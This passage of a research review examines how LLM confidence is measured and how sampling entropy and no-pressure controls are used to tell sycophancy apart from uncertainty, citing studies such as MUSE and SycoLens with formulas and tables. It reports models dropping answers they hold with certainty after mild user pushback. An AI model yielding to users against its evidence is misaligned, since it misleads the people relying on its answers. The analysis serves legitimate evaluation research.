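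Because of the clustering, the recalibrated stated confidence almost never exceeded 0.5. When Ghosh and colleagues split both scores at 0.5, they therefore found 90 answers with low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, and only 9 with the reverse. These counts misleadingly suggest that the models understated their confidence, but the average difference between the two scores was −0.006.

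Two of the study's five pre-registered hypotheses failed outright: that the three formats would agree, and that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated measure. Another had no support, and a fourth had partial support. The team could not test the fifth because the base model used almost only two of the five labels. The 842 questions come from only 10 of the 30 combinations, and each combination had 500 questions instead of the planned 2,000. All five models belong to one family and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

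Other studies rank the measures differently. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence beats sampling agreement in models that reason at length, when both use the same number of samples. With two samples, agreement had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.71 depending on the subject, though two samples can only match or differ, so the measure is crude. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three measures on 50 hard science questions put to one model, which are too few to decide between the measures. Sampling agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence was best at keeping errors out of the most confident answers.

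### The same answer after different prompts

Another problem with token probability is that an answer's probability depends on all the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured this effect. Five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four sets, which gives 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark as right or wrong, and recomputed the answer's length-normalized token probability with different text in front of it.

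In the bare context, the answer followed only the question and the word "Answer:". In the original context, it followed the full request and the word "Guess:", as it had when the model produced it. The average token probability was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the original one, and the AUROC of token probability rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Kim and Kang did not change stated confidence, so its AUROC was 0.702 in both cases. A researcher would therefore conclude that stated confidence is the better measure only if they used the bare context.

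AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the change in text must have reordered the answers as well as raising their probabilities. The change improved the ranking in all 20 settings. The better measure differed between the two contexts in 8 settings where the confidence intervals supported a clear winner in both, and in 5 more on the raw figures alone. With expected calibration error, the better measure also differed in 8 settings, even though the average error for token probability was almost identical in the two contexts (0.309 and 0.308). Those averages reflect opposite errors, since token probability was usually too low in the bare context and always too high in the original one.

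To find out which part of the text was responsible, Kim and Kang ran a prompt ablation, adding or removing one part of the prompt at a time. They tested four versions of the prompt, each with two alternative words to introduce the answer. The table gives the AUROC of token probability for each combination, using the same answers throughout.

| Text before the answer | Introduced by "Answer:" | Introduced by "Guess:" |
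|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Full request, without the part about probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full request | 0.709 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give only a short guess made the largest difference. A likely reason is that a chatbot often replies to a bare question with a full sentence, so the probability of the single word "Lyon" depends partly on how likely the model is to answer in one word. The instruction removes much of that variation. The dependence on phrasing illustrates Keeling and Street's objection that token probabilities attach to words and not to propositions. The request for a probability left the ranking almost unchanged after "Guess:" and made it slightly worse after "Answer:". The effect of each edit depends on the order of the edits, so Kim and Kang don't assign each part of the prompt a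 fixed share of the total.

A bare question is an unfavourable baseline. When Kim and Kang instead compared the full request with the short-guess instruction, the gap in AUROC between the two measures changed by only 0.050 on average, and no setting had a clear flip. Results were also steadier for multiple-choice questions, which they tested on two of the four sets. The measure with the higher AUROC never changed there, although the gap in calibration still changed a great deal for one of the five models.

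The obvious remedy is to compute token probability in the prompt that produced the answer, which Kim and Kang recommend when a model scores its own answers. But the result partly reflects the fact that the model chose those words in that prompt. Kim and Kang had each model answer every question a second time under the short-guess instruction, and the wording differed from the first answer on about 60% of questions. The two answers had nearly the same average probability in the bare context, but in the original context, the answer generated there scored 0.187 higher. An answer from elsewhere, such as a user's suggestion, will tend to score lower simply because the model didn't generate it in that prompt.

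Recalibration does not transfer between prompts either. Kim and Kang fitted a correction in one context and applied it in the other. In all 20 settings, this gave a worse Brier score than a correction fitted in the context where it was applied. The average difference was 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the method and the direction of transfer.

Different choices of prompt may explain some of the conflict between published results. Kim and Kang examined 12 earlier studies that used a total of 15 methods to compare stated confidence with a probability-based measure. They judged that nine methods measured the probability under a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six under a prompt that did. For four methods, they had to infer whether the prompt asked for confidence because the paper did not fully specify it.

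### Confidence in an answer the researcher supplies

Kim and Kang tested stated confidence by writing an answer after "Guess:" and letting the model add only the probability. The prompt did not say who had written the answer. When they supplied a model's own earlier answer, its average confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any setting, so the procedure itself has little effect.

The models' confidence in a correct answer depended on its wording. One question set lists several accepted forms of each answer, and confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative listed. The main form is closer to the models' own wording, matching their correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative.

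Correctness had less effect on the models' stated confidence. On average, they gave the main form of the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of such pairs, and gave the wrong one more in 22%. They did give low confidence, 0.18 on average, to answers taken from unrelated questions. Their stated confidence seems to reflect whether an answer is a plausible kind of answer more than whether it is correct.

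For a study of belief, the questions a model got wrong are the most telling. Its own wrong answer received 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, which Kim and Kang suggest may reflect agreement with what the model believes. However, the correct answer and the model's own wrong answer received about the same confidence, around 0.8. If these figures were degrees of belief, they would be incoherent, because two incompatible answers can't both have an 80% chance of being right.

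Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. Xia and colleagues compared five methods and found that stated confidence was the most sensitive to wording. In one of their examples, GPT-4o's confidence in a single answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 over seven versions of the request. In another, a Mistral model gave a wrong answer. Its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.96 across prompts, while token probability and P(True) both averaged 0.07.

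### Saturated and sparse scores

The shortage of low numbers in Ghosh and colleagues' data is typical of small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions each, and on average 91.7% of the confidence reports were 95 or above. Two models never reported confidence below 50. Token probability explained almost none of the variation in stated confidence. Cacioli calls this a failure of validity, not calibration, because no rescaling can repair it. Replacing the number with ten verbal categories did not help. With the categories, accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models, so the request for confidence had disrupted the answers.

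Larger models also use very few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that another model used only eight distinct values on a sentiment test and reported exactly 95% more than half the time. Many answers therefore have the same confidence, which can affect comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy as it rejected its least confident answers. Sampling agreement ranked best or worst depending on how they drew the curve between the few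 available points.

The pattern persists in more recent models, but to varying degrees. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90 or above for almost all of its answers, while the confidence stated by Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more. In one condition, 123 answers from GPT-5.6-sol had an average stated confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%.

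Stated confidence can be informative even when a model uses few distinct values. GPT-5.2 used only 21 values in Dai and Wang's tests, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.88. A scale from 0 to 20 worked somewhat better than one from 0 to 100 for every model they tried. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' confidence ratings still clustered near the top.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of stated confidence with a model's internal probabilities. They tested 30 open models and, on eight classification tasks, compared the stated score with the probability of the chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135. When they averaged each measure over a whole task before comparing them, the correlation was 0.48. As with the recalibrated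 scores in Ghosh and colleagues' study, the two measures agreed mainly on which tasks and models had high confidence, and much less on which answers did.

Models that used a wider range of stated confidence values tended to show a higher correlation between those values and their internal probabilities, but also larger gaps between the two. Zhang and colleagues also put criticism, approval or irrelevant remarks before the question. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to the internal probability. The same could happen in studies that ask for confidence after a user has spoken.

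### Larger and newer models

The measures do not clearly agree better in larger models. In the base models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the correlation between stated confidence and internal probability rose with size. In instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the ones people use, it levelled off or fell because the larger models' internal probabilities were nearly all close to 1. Newer versions did not reliably improve either, as the correlation was higher in Llama 3.1 than in Llama 3 but lower in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5.

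Kim and Kang repeated their main experiment on four models of 14 to 72 billion parameters and found that the choice of context mattered at least as much as it had in the smaller models. Two studies examine how well a model's expressed confidence matches other signs of its confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that more capable models do not reliably show a better match. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training a model to reason does not by itself improve the match, and that neither size nor accuracy predicts it.

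Larger and newer models tend to be better at predicting whether they are right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models and found that the calibration and discrimination of both stated confidence and token probability improved with size, though the gains shrank among the largest models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives a Brier score of 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.103 for the later Claude Opus 4.6. Murphy's formula helps to check whether this improvement comes only from higher accuracy. A constant guess at each model's own accuracy would have scored 0.220 for the older model and 0.182 for the newer one. Stated confidence beat the constant guess by 0.029 in the older model and 0.079 in the newer one, so it had become more informative.

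Two confidence measures can both get better at predicting correctness and still disagree about particular answers. It is largely unknown whether stated and internal confidence converge in the most capable models, because Kim and Kang, and Zhang and colleagues, compared them only in open models, whose probabilities anyone can compute.

### Disagreement and belief

Two noisy readings of the same quantity can also have a low correlation, so a low correlation alone does not prove that two measures capture different things. If the errors are random and independent, the expected correlation between two readings of one quantity is

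$$\rho = \sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their reliabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.63 between a model's stated confidence on two runs through the same questions, though the second run supplied the answers. Taken as a reliability, this would allow a correlation of 0.79 with an error-free reading of the same quantity. For random error alone to reduce the correlation to Zhang and colleagues' average of 0.135, the reliability of stated confidence would have to be about 0.02.

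Reliability may be that low in models that state 95% for nearly everything, which would make stated confidence almost useless as a covariate. If the reliability of stated confidence is closer to 0.63, it must largely measure something other than the internal probability. In either case, a researcher can't treat the two measures as interchangeable.

When two measures give very different figures for the same answer, at most one of them can be the model's degree of belief. If a model states 95% confidence in an answer that it gives in three samples out of ten, it can't be both 95% and 30% sure. The same reasoning applies to one measure taken in two contexts. Kim and Kang report average token probabilities of 0.149 and 0.732 for the same answers to the same questions, and they regard neither context as a neutral baseline.

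It is also possible that none of the measures captures a belief, as Keeling and Street's doubts suggest. A measure's success at predicting correctness can't show whether it does. Agreement between measures would be better evidence, but only if they could have disagreed. That is doubtful when one measure is a probe that researchers trained to predict the other.

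## Sampling entropy used to separate sycophancy from uncertainty

If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, but drops it when a user suggests another, uncertainty seems an unlikely explanation. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test based on this idea, called MUSE (Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation). The test sorts questions by the entropy of the model's repeated answers. Giving in to the user counts as "pure sycophancy" on questions with zero entropy and as driven by uncertainty on the rest.

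### The procedure

The test starts with multiple-choice questions that have ten options. A model first answers each question up to 100 times at temperature 1. The measure of its uncertainty is *H*, the entropy of the shares of answers that went to each option. This is the text-only version of semantic entropy, with the options as the groups.

The second step uses a shorter version of the question, with the correct answer and three wrong options chosen at random. The model picks one. The user then offers a fifth option, also wrong, and the model must keep its answer or switch. The switch rate is the share of questions on which it switches, whether or not its first answer was right. In the main experiment, the user expresses no opinion and only asks the model to consider the new option and decide between the two.

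Guo and colleagues tested six open models of 24 to 70 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The four tasks were medical diagnosis, medical treatment, economics and business, with 631 to 921 questions each. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. To save money, the team gave GPT-5.4 only 300 questions per task and drew only 50 samples per question.

### Switch rates before and after the filter

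The models switched more often on questions with entropy above zero in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The table shows some of these combinations. The first three columns of figures are the reported switch rates, and the last is calculated from them.

| Model and task | All questions | Zero entropy | Entropy above zero | Share of questions above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 9.9% | 7.0% | 77.2% | 4% |
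| Qwen 2.5 32B, diagnosis | 52.3% | 48.9% | 67.2% | 19% |
| Mistral 3.2 24B, diagnosis | 43.2% | 37.1% | 50.5% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B, diagnosis | 41.0% | 39.9% | 53.2% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4, business | 20.4% | 13.9% | 29.9% | 41% |

Let $s_0$ be the switch rate at zero entropy, $s_1$ the rate above it, and *w* the share of questions above it. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two:

$$s = s_0 + w\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

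For Llama on economics, *w* is 2.9 divided by 70.2, or about 4%, which is roughly 35 of the 844 questions. Uncertainty raised Llama's switch rate by 70 points, but on so few questions that the filter lowers the overall rate by less than 3 points. The correction can therefore be small even when the switch rate rises steeply with uncertainty.

Averaged over the seven models, the filter also lowers the switch rate only slightly, by 2.1 to 3.0 points depending on the task. Guo and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations consistently overestimate sycophancy, but by their own definition most switches are still sycophantic. For Qwen on diagnosis, about three quarters of all switches occurred on questions with zero entropy.

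Filtering to zero entropy changes few rankings. Of the 84 pairwise comparisons between models (21 on each of four tasks), 6 reverse, all between neighbours in the ranking. On diagnosis, for example, Mistral switches 2.2 points more often than Gemma overall but 2.8 points less often at zero entropy. Both gaps are about one standard error, so the data do not establish either order. The clearest change is on business questions, where GPT-5.4 switches 5.9 points more often than Gemma overall but almost exactly as often at zero entropy.

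The filtered figures also compare models on different questions. Gemma's rate on diagnosis covers about 92% of the questions and Mistral's covers about 54%, which may be the easier ones. A fairer comparison would use only the questions on which both models have zero entropy. Some switches might also have happened even if the user had suggested nothing, which MUSE can't detect because it has no control condition without pressure.

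### How much certainty unanimous draws prove

A model can have some chance of giving a different answer and still give the same one in every draw. Let *p* be the probability of its usual answer. If the draws are independent, all *k* of them give that answer with probability $p^k$. A one-sided 95% bound rules out any value of *p* that would produce this result less than 5% of the time, which leaves

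$$p^k \ge 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1 - p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The last column below shows the true entropy at the bound if one other answer has all the remaining probability.

| Unanimous draws | Highest chance of a different answer | Entropy at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.8 bits |
| 50 | 6% | 0.3 bits |
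| 100 | 3% | 0.2 bits |

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, make the same point about their own study, where 21 agreeing draws leave room for a 13% chance of the other answer. This bound is the worst case for a single question, and the chance will be lower for most unanimous answers. The problem is minor with 100 draws, but with ten, a model described as having "absolute certainty" could give another answer a quarter of the time.

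The filter also becomes stricter as the number of draws increases. A question on which the model gives another answer 1% of the time has a 61% chance of passing with 50 draws and a 37% chance with 100. The filter was therefore looser for GPT-5.4 than for the other six models. The uncertain group combines questions with one different answer in 100 (0.08 bits) and questions on which the model was guessing among four options (2 bits).

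Guo and colleagues chose sampling over token probability and stated confidence because earlier studies had found that length and syntax distort token probability and that stated confidence matches accuracy poorly. They did not test either alternative. The objection about length matters little when the answer is a single letter. When a model replies directly in a fixed format, the 100 draws estimate the probabilities of the letters at temperature 1. For the six open models, one call per question could have provided those probabilities without sampling error. This would also have eliminated the category of absolute certainty, because the formula that converts a model's scores into probabilities never yields exactly zero. The team would have had to choose and defend a cut-off for certainty.

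### The options behind the entropy

It is unclear whether the entropy covers all the original options or only a reduced set. Guo and colleagues give a first-step prompt that lists them all, and they describe the entropies as covering a ten-option answer space. But they also plot separate entropy distributions for reduced sets of options, and they report that switch rates climb as entropy approaches 2 bits (the maximum is 2 bits for four options and 3.32 for ten).

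The difference matters whenever the model's top answer among the ten options is wrong. The shorter question keeps only three of the nine wrong options, so that answer is missing two times in three. The model then has to choose another option, and the agreement among its samples on the ten-option question is a poor guide to how certain it is of this second choice. One time in nine, the missing answer is the one the user suggests, so a model that switches to it is returning to its original answer.

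The model's favourite answer is probably often wrong on the two medical tasks, whose questions come from a benchmark of difficult exam questions. *MedXpertQA* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports an accuracy of 15.1% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 24.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 10% for guessing. If Qwen was about as accurate in MUSE, the user suggested Qwen's own favourite answer on roughly 9% of the medical questions. Those cases could account for up to 9 of the 49 points of "pure sycophancy" on diagnosis.

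The problem is worse in an ablation in which Guo and colleagues varied how plausible the options were. They ranked the nine wrong options by how often the model had chosen them in the first step. The initial question contains the correct answer and three wrong options, and the user then suggests a fourth wrong option. In the most plausible set, the user suggests the top-ranked wrong option, and the initial question contains those ranked second to fourth. In the least plausible set, the user suggests the bottom-ranked option, and the initial question contains those ranked sixth to eighth. Models generally switched more often with the most plausible set, both at zero entropy and above it. At zero entropy, the least plausible set gave much the same rates as options drawn at random, because models rarely choose most of the ten options.

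The team concludes that plausibility increases both kinds of yielding. But whenever the model's top-ranked answer is wrong, it is also the top-ranked wrong option. At Qwen's reported accuracy, this would happen on about 85% of the medical questions. Many of the extra switches may therefore show a model choosing the answer it already ranked first once the user makes it available, which requires no deference to the user.

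### Consistent errors and experts

Even if the entropy and the switch concerned the same options, zero entropy would not show that the model had good reason to keep its answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, where 15 samples and the model's most likely answer all agree and are all wrong. In four models, semantic entropy separated errors that varied between samples from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, around or below chance. Some drop is expected by definition, because the sampled answers don't vary. P(True) did better on these errors, at 0.53 to 0.75, so another estimator might have detected uncertainty in some of the answers that MUSE treats as certain. Varying errors were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were not.

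In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) divided questions by whether the model could solve them. They gave eight models logic puzzles, and in each conversation a user pushed a wrong answer three times. A puzzle counted as solvable for a model if it got at least 80% of its first answers right in the other conversations about that puzzle, and as unsolvable if it got at most 20%. On the harder puzzles, the models ended up adopting the user's answer in 3.5% of conversations about solvable puzzles and 35.5% of those about unsolvable ones.

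Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to a puzzle and then accepts the user's answer. MUSE would classify this as pure sycophancy, while Yang and colleagues would classify it as deference by a model that can't solve the problem. Their classification is better for judging whether the model gave up something it could work out, but worse for judging whether it abandoned a belief, because a model can firmly believe a wrong answer.

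Yielding at zero entropy can also be the right decision when an expert speaks. Let *q* be the chance that the model's consistent answer is right and *e* the chance that the expert's is. If their errors are independent and fall evenly over the wrong options, then once they disagree, the odds that the expert is right and the model wrong are

$$(1-q)\,e \;:\; q\,(1-e)$$

These odds favour the expert exactly when *e* is greater than *q*. If a model is right 20% of the time and hears from a physician who is right 60% of the time, it should switch, because the odds are six to one in the physician's favour. If the model is right 95% of the time, it should keep its answer. Entropy is relevant only as evidence about *q*, and it can be misleading on questions as hard as the medical ones.

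*Pander Score* (2026) likewise holds that a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic, and it screened its prompts to exclude new evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as moving further towards the user's view than the evidence justifies. Applying that definition requires an estimate of how strong the user's statement is as evidence, which MUSE doesn't supply.

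In a second ablation, Guo and colleagues compared the neutral request with two stronger ones. In the assertive version, the user says they believe the new option is correct. In the authoritative version, the user says an attending physician or a panel of senior economists reviewed the question and suggested that option. Models generally switched more often as the claimed expertise rose, but the effect differed between models. On economics questions, authority raised only the switch rate at zero entropy in Mistral and Qwen. In GPT-5.4 it changed only how the switch rate rose with entropy, and in Olmo 3.1 32B it did both.

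The team describes this as a vulnerability created by alignment training, the later stage of training that shapes a model into an assistant. But they also recommend that a model assisting physicians remain open to expert correction. The suggested option was always wrong, so switching never improved a model's score, but the model had no access to that information. The neutral version has the opposite weakness as a test of sycophancy, because the user takes no position for the model to side with. The assertive version is the fairest test of the three, since the user takes a side but offers no credentials.

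### Ignorance and ambiguity

Entropy above zero is also open to more than one reading. Guo and colleagues set out to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge or ability. Aleatoric uncertainty, by contrast, comes from the question itself, as when several answers are right. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, write the two as parts of a sum. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of answers and *p* the model's:

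$$\underbrace{CE(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{KL(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

*CE* is the cross-entropy, the average surprise of someone who expects *p* when answers follow $p^*$. *KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the part of that surprise due to the mismatch between *p* and $p^*$.

Tomov and colleagues prove that *p* alone does not determine the ignorance term. Whatever distribution a model produces over *K* answers, its ignorance is zero if the true distribution is the same. If the truth is instead the answer to which the model gave the lowest probability, its ignorance is at least log *K*, because that probability is at most 1/*K*. The model's samples have the same distribution in both cases, so no formula applied to them can distinguish the two.

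MUSE partly avoids this problem because each question has one answer marked correct. Tomov and colleagues show that high entropy implies ignorance in that setting, since a model that spreads its answers can't be giving nearly all its probability to the right one. Low entropy implies knowledge only with high probability, and only if the model performs well on average. The reported accuracies on the medical questions make it doubtful that the models meet that condition.

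The protection disappears if a researcher applies the method to open questions, which Guo and colleagues suggest is possible. A request to name one essential component of a fire has several right answers, like the question about headache drugs. If a model named heat, fuel and oxygen equally often, MUSE would classify the model as uncertain and attribute a switch from "heat" to "fuel" to that uncertainty.

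### Informational and normative influence

Guo and colleagues compare yielding under uncertainty to informational influence, in which people follow others because they think the others know something. They compare yielding at zero entropy to normative influence, in which people go along to win acceptance or avoid conflict. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew this distinction between the two kinds of influence in 1955.

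The analogy relies on ruling out uncertainty, which is not enough to show that the model yielded to social pressure. A model that gives consistent answers can still take an expert's view as information, and an unsure model can still yield to please the user. The link to alignment training is also an inference, because the team tested only models that had already been through it. They acknowledge this and propose a comparison with base models.

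A direct test of normative influence changes the social stakes while holding the evidence constant. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether a group should display an apple or a banana. They gave each model a private preference and told it that other members favoured the other fruit. Four of the six models went along with the others more often when the ballot was named than when it was anonymous. Since the names add no information about the fruit, the difference is evidence of normative influence. To test informational influence, they told the models that the others had already seen the room, and conformity rose in five of the six.

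Another experiment's results conflict with the mapping in MUSE. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models, giving each one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, all with a stated accuracy. A rational decision-maker would give every source a weight of 1. When the sources were 67% or 70% accurate, the models gave all of them too little weight. When the sources were only 55% accurate, the models gave the advisers a weight above 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. The study interprets this excess weight as resembling normative influence, but it appeared where uncertainty was highest, where MUSE would classify yielding as informational. The evidence is inconclusive because each level of accuracy came with a different task, so the legal setting of the 55% condition may explain part of the result.

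## Sampling agreement with a no-pressure control, in eleven frontier models

SycoLens (Huang and Zhang, October 2026) has a no-pressure control, which MUSE lacks. It runs the same short conversation with and without a user's objection and takes the difference between the two as the effect of the objection.

### One conversation, with and without the objection

Each conversation has a question, an answer the model gave earlier (copied in unchanged), and one line from the user, followed by a request to answer again. The control removes only the user's line. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The cross-model averages below cover ten of them because Huang and Zhang added GPT-6 Astra later.

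Most of the questions come from a set of 240 short first-person accounts, such as one in which the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. The model judges whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. The study assumes no right answer to these questions, so it measures how far a verdict moves, not whether it gets worse.

The user's lines fall into two families. Opinion lines assert the opposite verdict, as in "I'm fairly confident this was wrong". Dispute lines challenge the answer without naming another, as in "I don't think your answer is right" or a bare "Are you sure?". For question *i*, let $r_{i,\text{line}}$ be the share of replays in which the model leaves its earlier answer after the user's line, and $r_{i,\text{control}}$ the share in which it does so without the line. The effect over *N* questions is

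$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{i,\text{line}} - r_{i,\text{control}}\right)$$

To measure uncertainty, the team first had each model answer each moral question 21 times in fresh conversations. If *p* is the share of draws that gave one of the two verdicts, the question's boundary proximity is

$$u = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

This is 0 when all the draws agree and 1 when they split evenly. It equals twice the share of the rarer verdict, so it is sampling agreement *A* on a different scale: $u = 2(1 - A)$. The table gives its value for four splits, and the last column gives the chance that two new draws differ.

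| Draws for each verdict | Agreement | *u* | Entropy (bits) | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 9% |
| 17 and 4 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 31% |
| 11 and 10 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 50% |

With only two possible answers, agreement, *u* and entropy rank the questions in the same order, so the choice among them matters little. The draws and the flips concern the same two verdicts, which avoids MUSE's problem of changing option sets. Huang and Zhang count a question as near the boundary when *u* is at least 0.35, which requires at least 4 of the 21 draws to fall on the minority side.

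### Flips that need no pressure

An answer that is close to 50:50 may change the second time anyone asks, whatever the user says. Suppose the second answer ignores the first and both are random draws. They differ if the first is the commoner verdict and the second the rarer one, which has probability $p(1-p)$, or the other way round, which has the same probability. The redraw rate is therefore

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

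When a model's sampled answers split 17 to 4, two independent samples will differ 31% of the time. Raw flips and sampling disagreement therefore share a cause, and a study without a control would find that they rise together even in a model that never deferred to anyone.

The expected rate also depends on which answer the researcher puts back into the conversation. SycoLens normally replays an answer from the majority side. If the samples split 17 to 4, a second answer drawn independently of the first would contradict a majority-side answer 19% of the time (4/21) and a minority-side answer 81% of the time (17/21).

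Models that can see their earlier answer change it less often than they would if they answered again without seeing it. On the moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that unpressured changes were far below the redraw rate in every model. When they replayed a model's own answers from the side it chose less often, the models reversed about 33% of them, while a redraw would have reversed 79%. On a set of arithmetic tasks, three models changed at most 1.1% of their answers in the hardest settings, where a redraw would have changed 27% to 41%.

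Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again without giving any advice. The model never changed its answer when it could see it, but sometimes did when a placeholder replaced it. Confidence also seems to depend on whose answer it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Fresh samples can't measure these effects, because a fresh conversation contains no earlier answer.

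Using the redraw rate in place of a control would therefore be a mistake. Suppose a model drops 40% of its answers under pressure and 3% in the control, on questions where a redraw would change 19%. The effect of the pressure is 37 points, but subtracting the redraw rate would give 21. Using a raw flip rate with no baseline is also unsafe, because it counts every changed answer as sycophancy, including those that would change without pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in some arithmetic settings with no pressure.

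The side of the replayed answer also matters under pressure. With a mild opposing opinion, nine of the ten models dropped their minority-side answers 32.5 to 76.8 points more often than in the control, largely regardless of what the user's line said. Huang and Zhang interpret this mostly as a return to the model's usual verdict rather than deference. Since *u* is the same for both sides of a question, a study that adjusts for it also needs to record which side the model took.

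### Near the boundary and far from it

With the control subtracted, pressure still moved the models much more on questions they were uncertain about. A mild opposing opinion moved them 39.7 points more on questions near the boundary than on those with unanimous draws, and a mild dispute moved them 36.5 points more. The opinion moved Sonnet 5 by 91.7 points near the boundary, compared with 25.5 points overall, though only ten questions were near its boundary.

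These differences don't show that models give the user's view more weight when they are unsure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates the lead of a model's answer over the suggested one, measured in log-odds, from the suggestion's push against that lead. An answer flips only if the push is at least as large as the lead. In tests on open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a claim placed before the question pushed about equally hard at every level of certainty, while the leads varied several times more than the push did.

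The same push from the user can lower one answer's probability much more than another's. An answer with 81% probability has a lead of $\ln(0.81/0.19) \approx 1.45$, and one with 99% has a lead of about 4.6. A push of 2 lowers the first probability by 44 points, to about 37%, and the second by 6 points, to about 93%.

Near-boundary questions nevertheless contribute little to a model's overall score because there are few of them. Sonnet 5 has ten, which account for about 15% of its total effect. Each model gave unanimous draws on 175 to 223 of the 240 questions. In the three models that the opinion moved most, these questions supplied 53% to 61% of the total effect. For example, Sonnet 5 called the narrator's treatment of the wound acceptable in all 21 draws and in the control, but switched to "wrong" after one mildly worded opinion. On some unanimous questions, the model will have had a small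 chance of giving the other verdict that 21 draws missed, so these percentages somewhat overstate how much of the effect comes from settled answers. Even so, they are consistent with MUSE's finding that uncertainty leaves much of the yielding unexplained.

Certainty did even less to prevent switching in some of the older open models. When a user replied to a correct answer by naming another option, the chat-trained versions that Yao and colleagues tested switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. OLMo-2 gave up all of its most certain answers, whereas Qwen2.5 gave up about a quarter of its most certain ones. At the other extreme, Claude Opus 5 did not measurably yield to either mild line at any level of *u*, and GPT-6 Astra changed its first answer in 2 of 24,000 replays. In models like these, there is almost no yielding for an uncertainty covariate to explain.

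Researchers also can't replace *u* with a shared rating of each question's difficulty, because a question that is ambiguous for one model is often settled for another. The share of draws for each verdict correlated strongly between models (median 0.92), but the sets of questions near each model's boundary overlapped only weakly.

### Rankings that depend on the wording and the answer format

The models most swayed by an opinion differed from those most swayed by a dispute. The table gives the overall effects, in percentage points, for free-text answers.

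| Model | Mild opposing opinion | Mild dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

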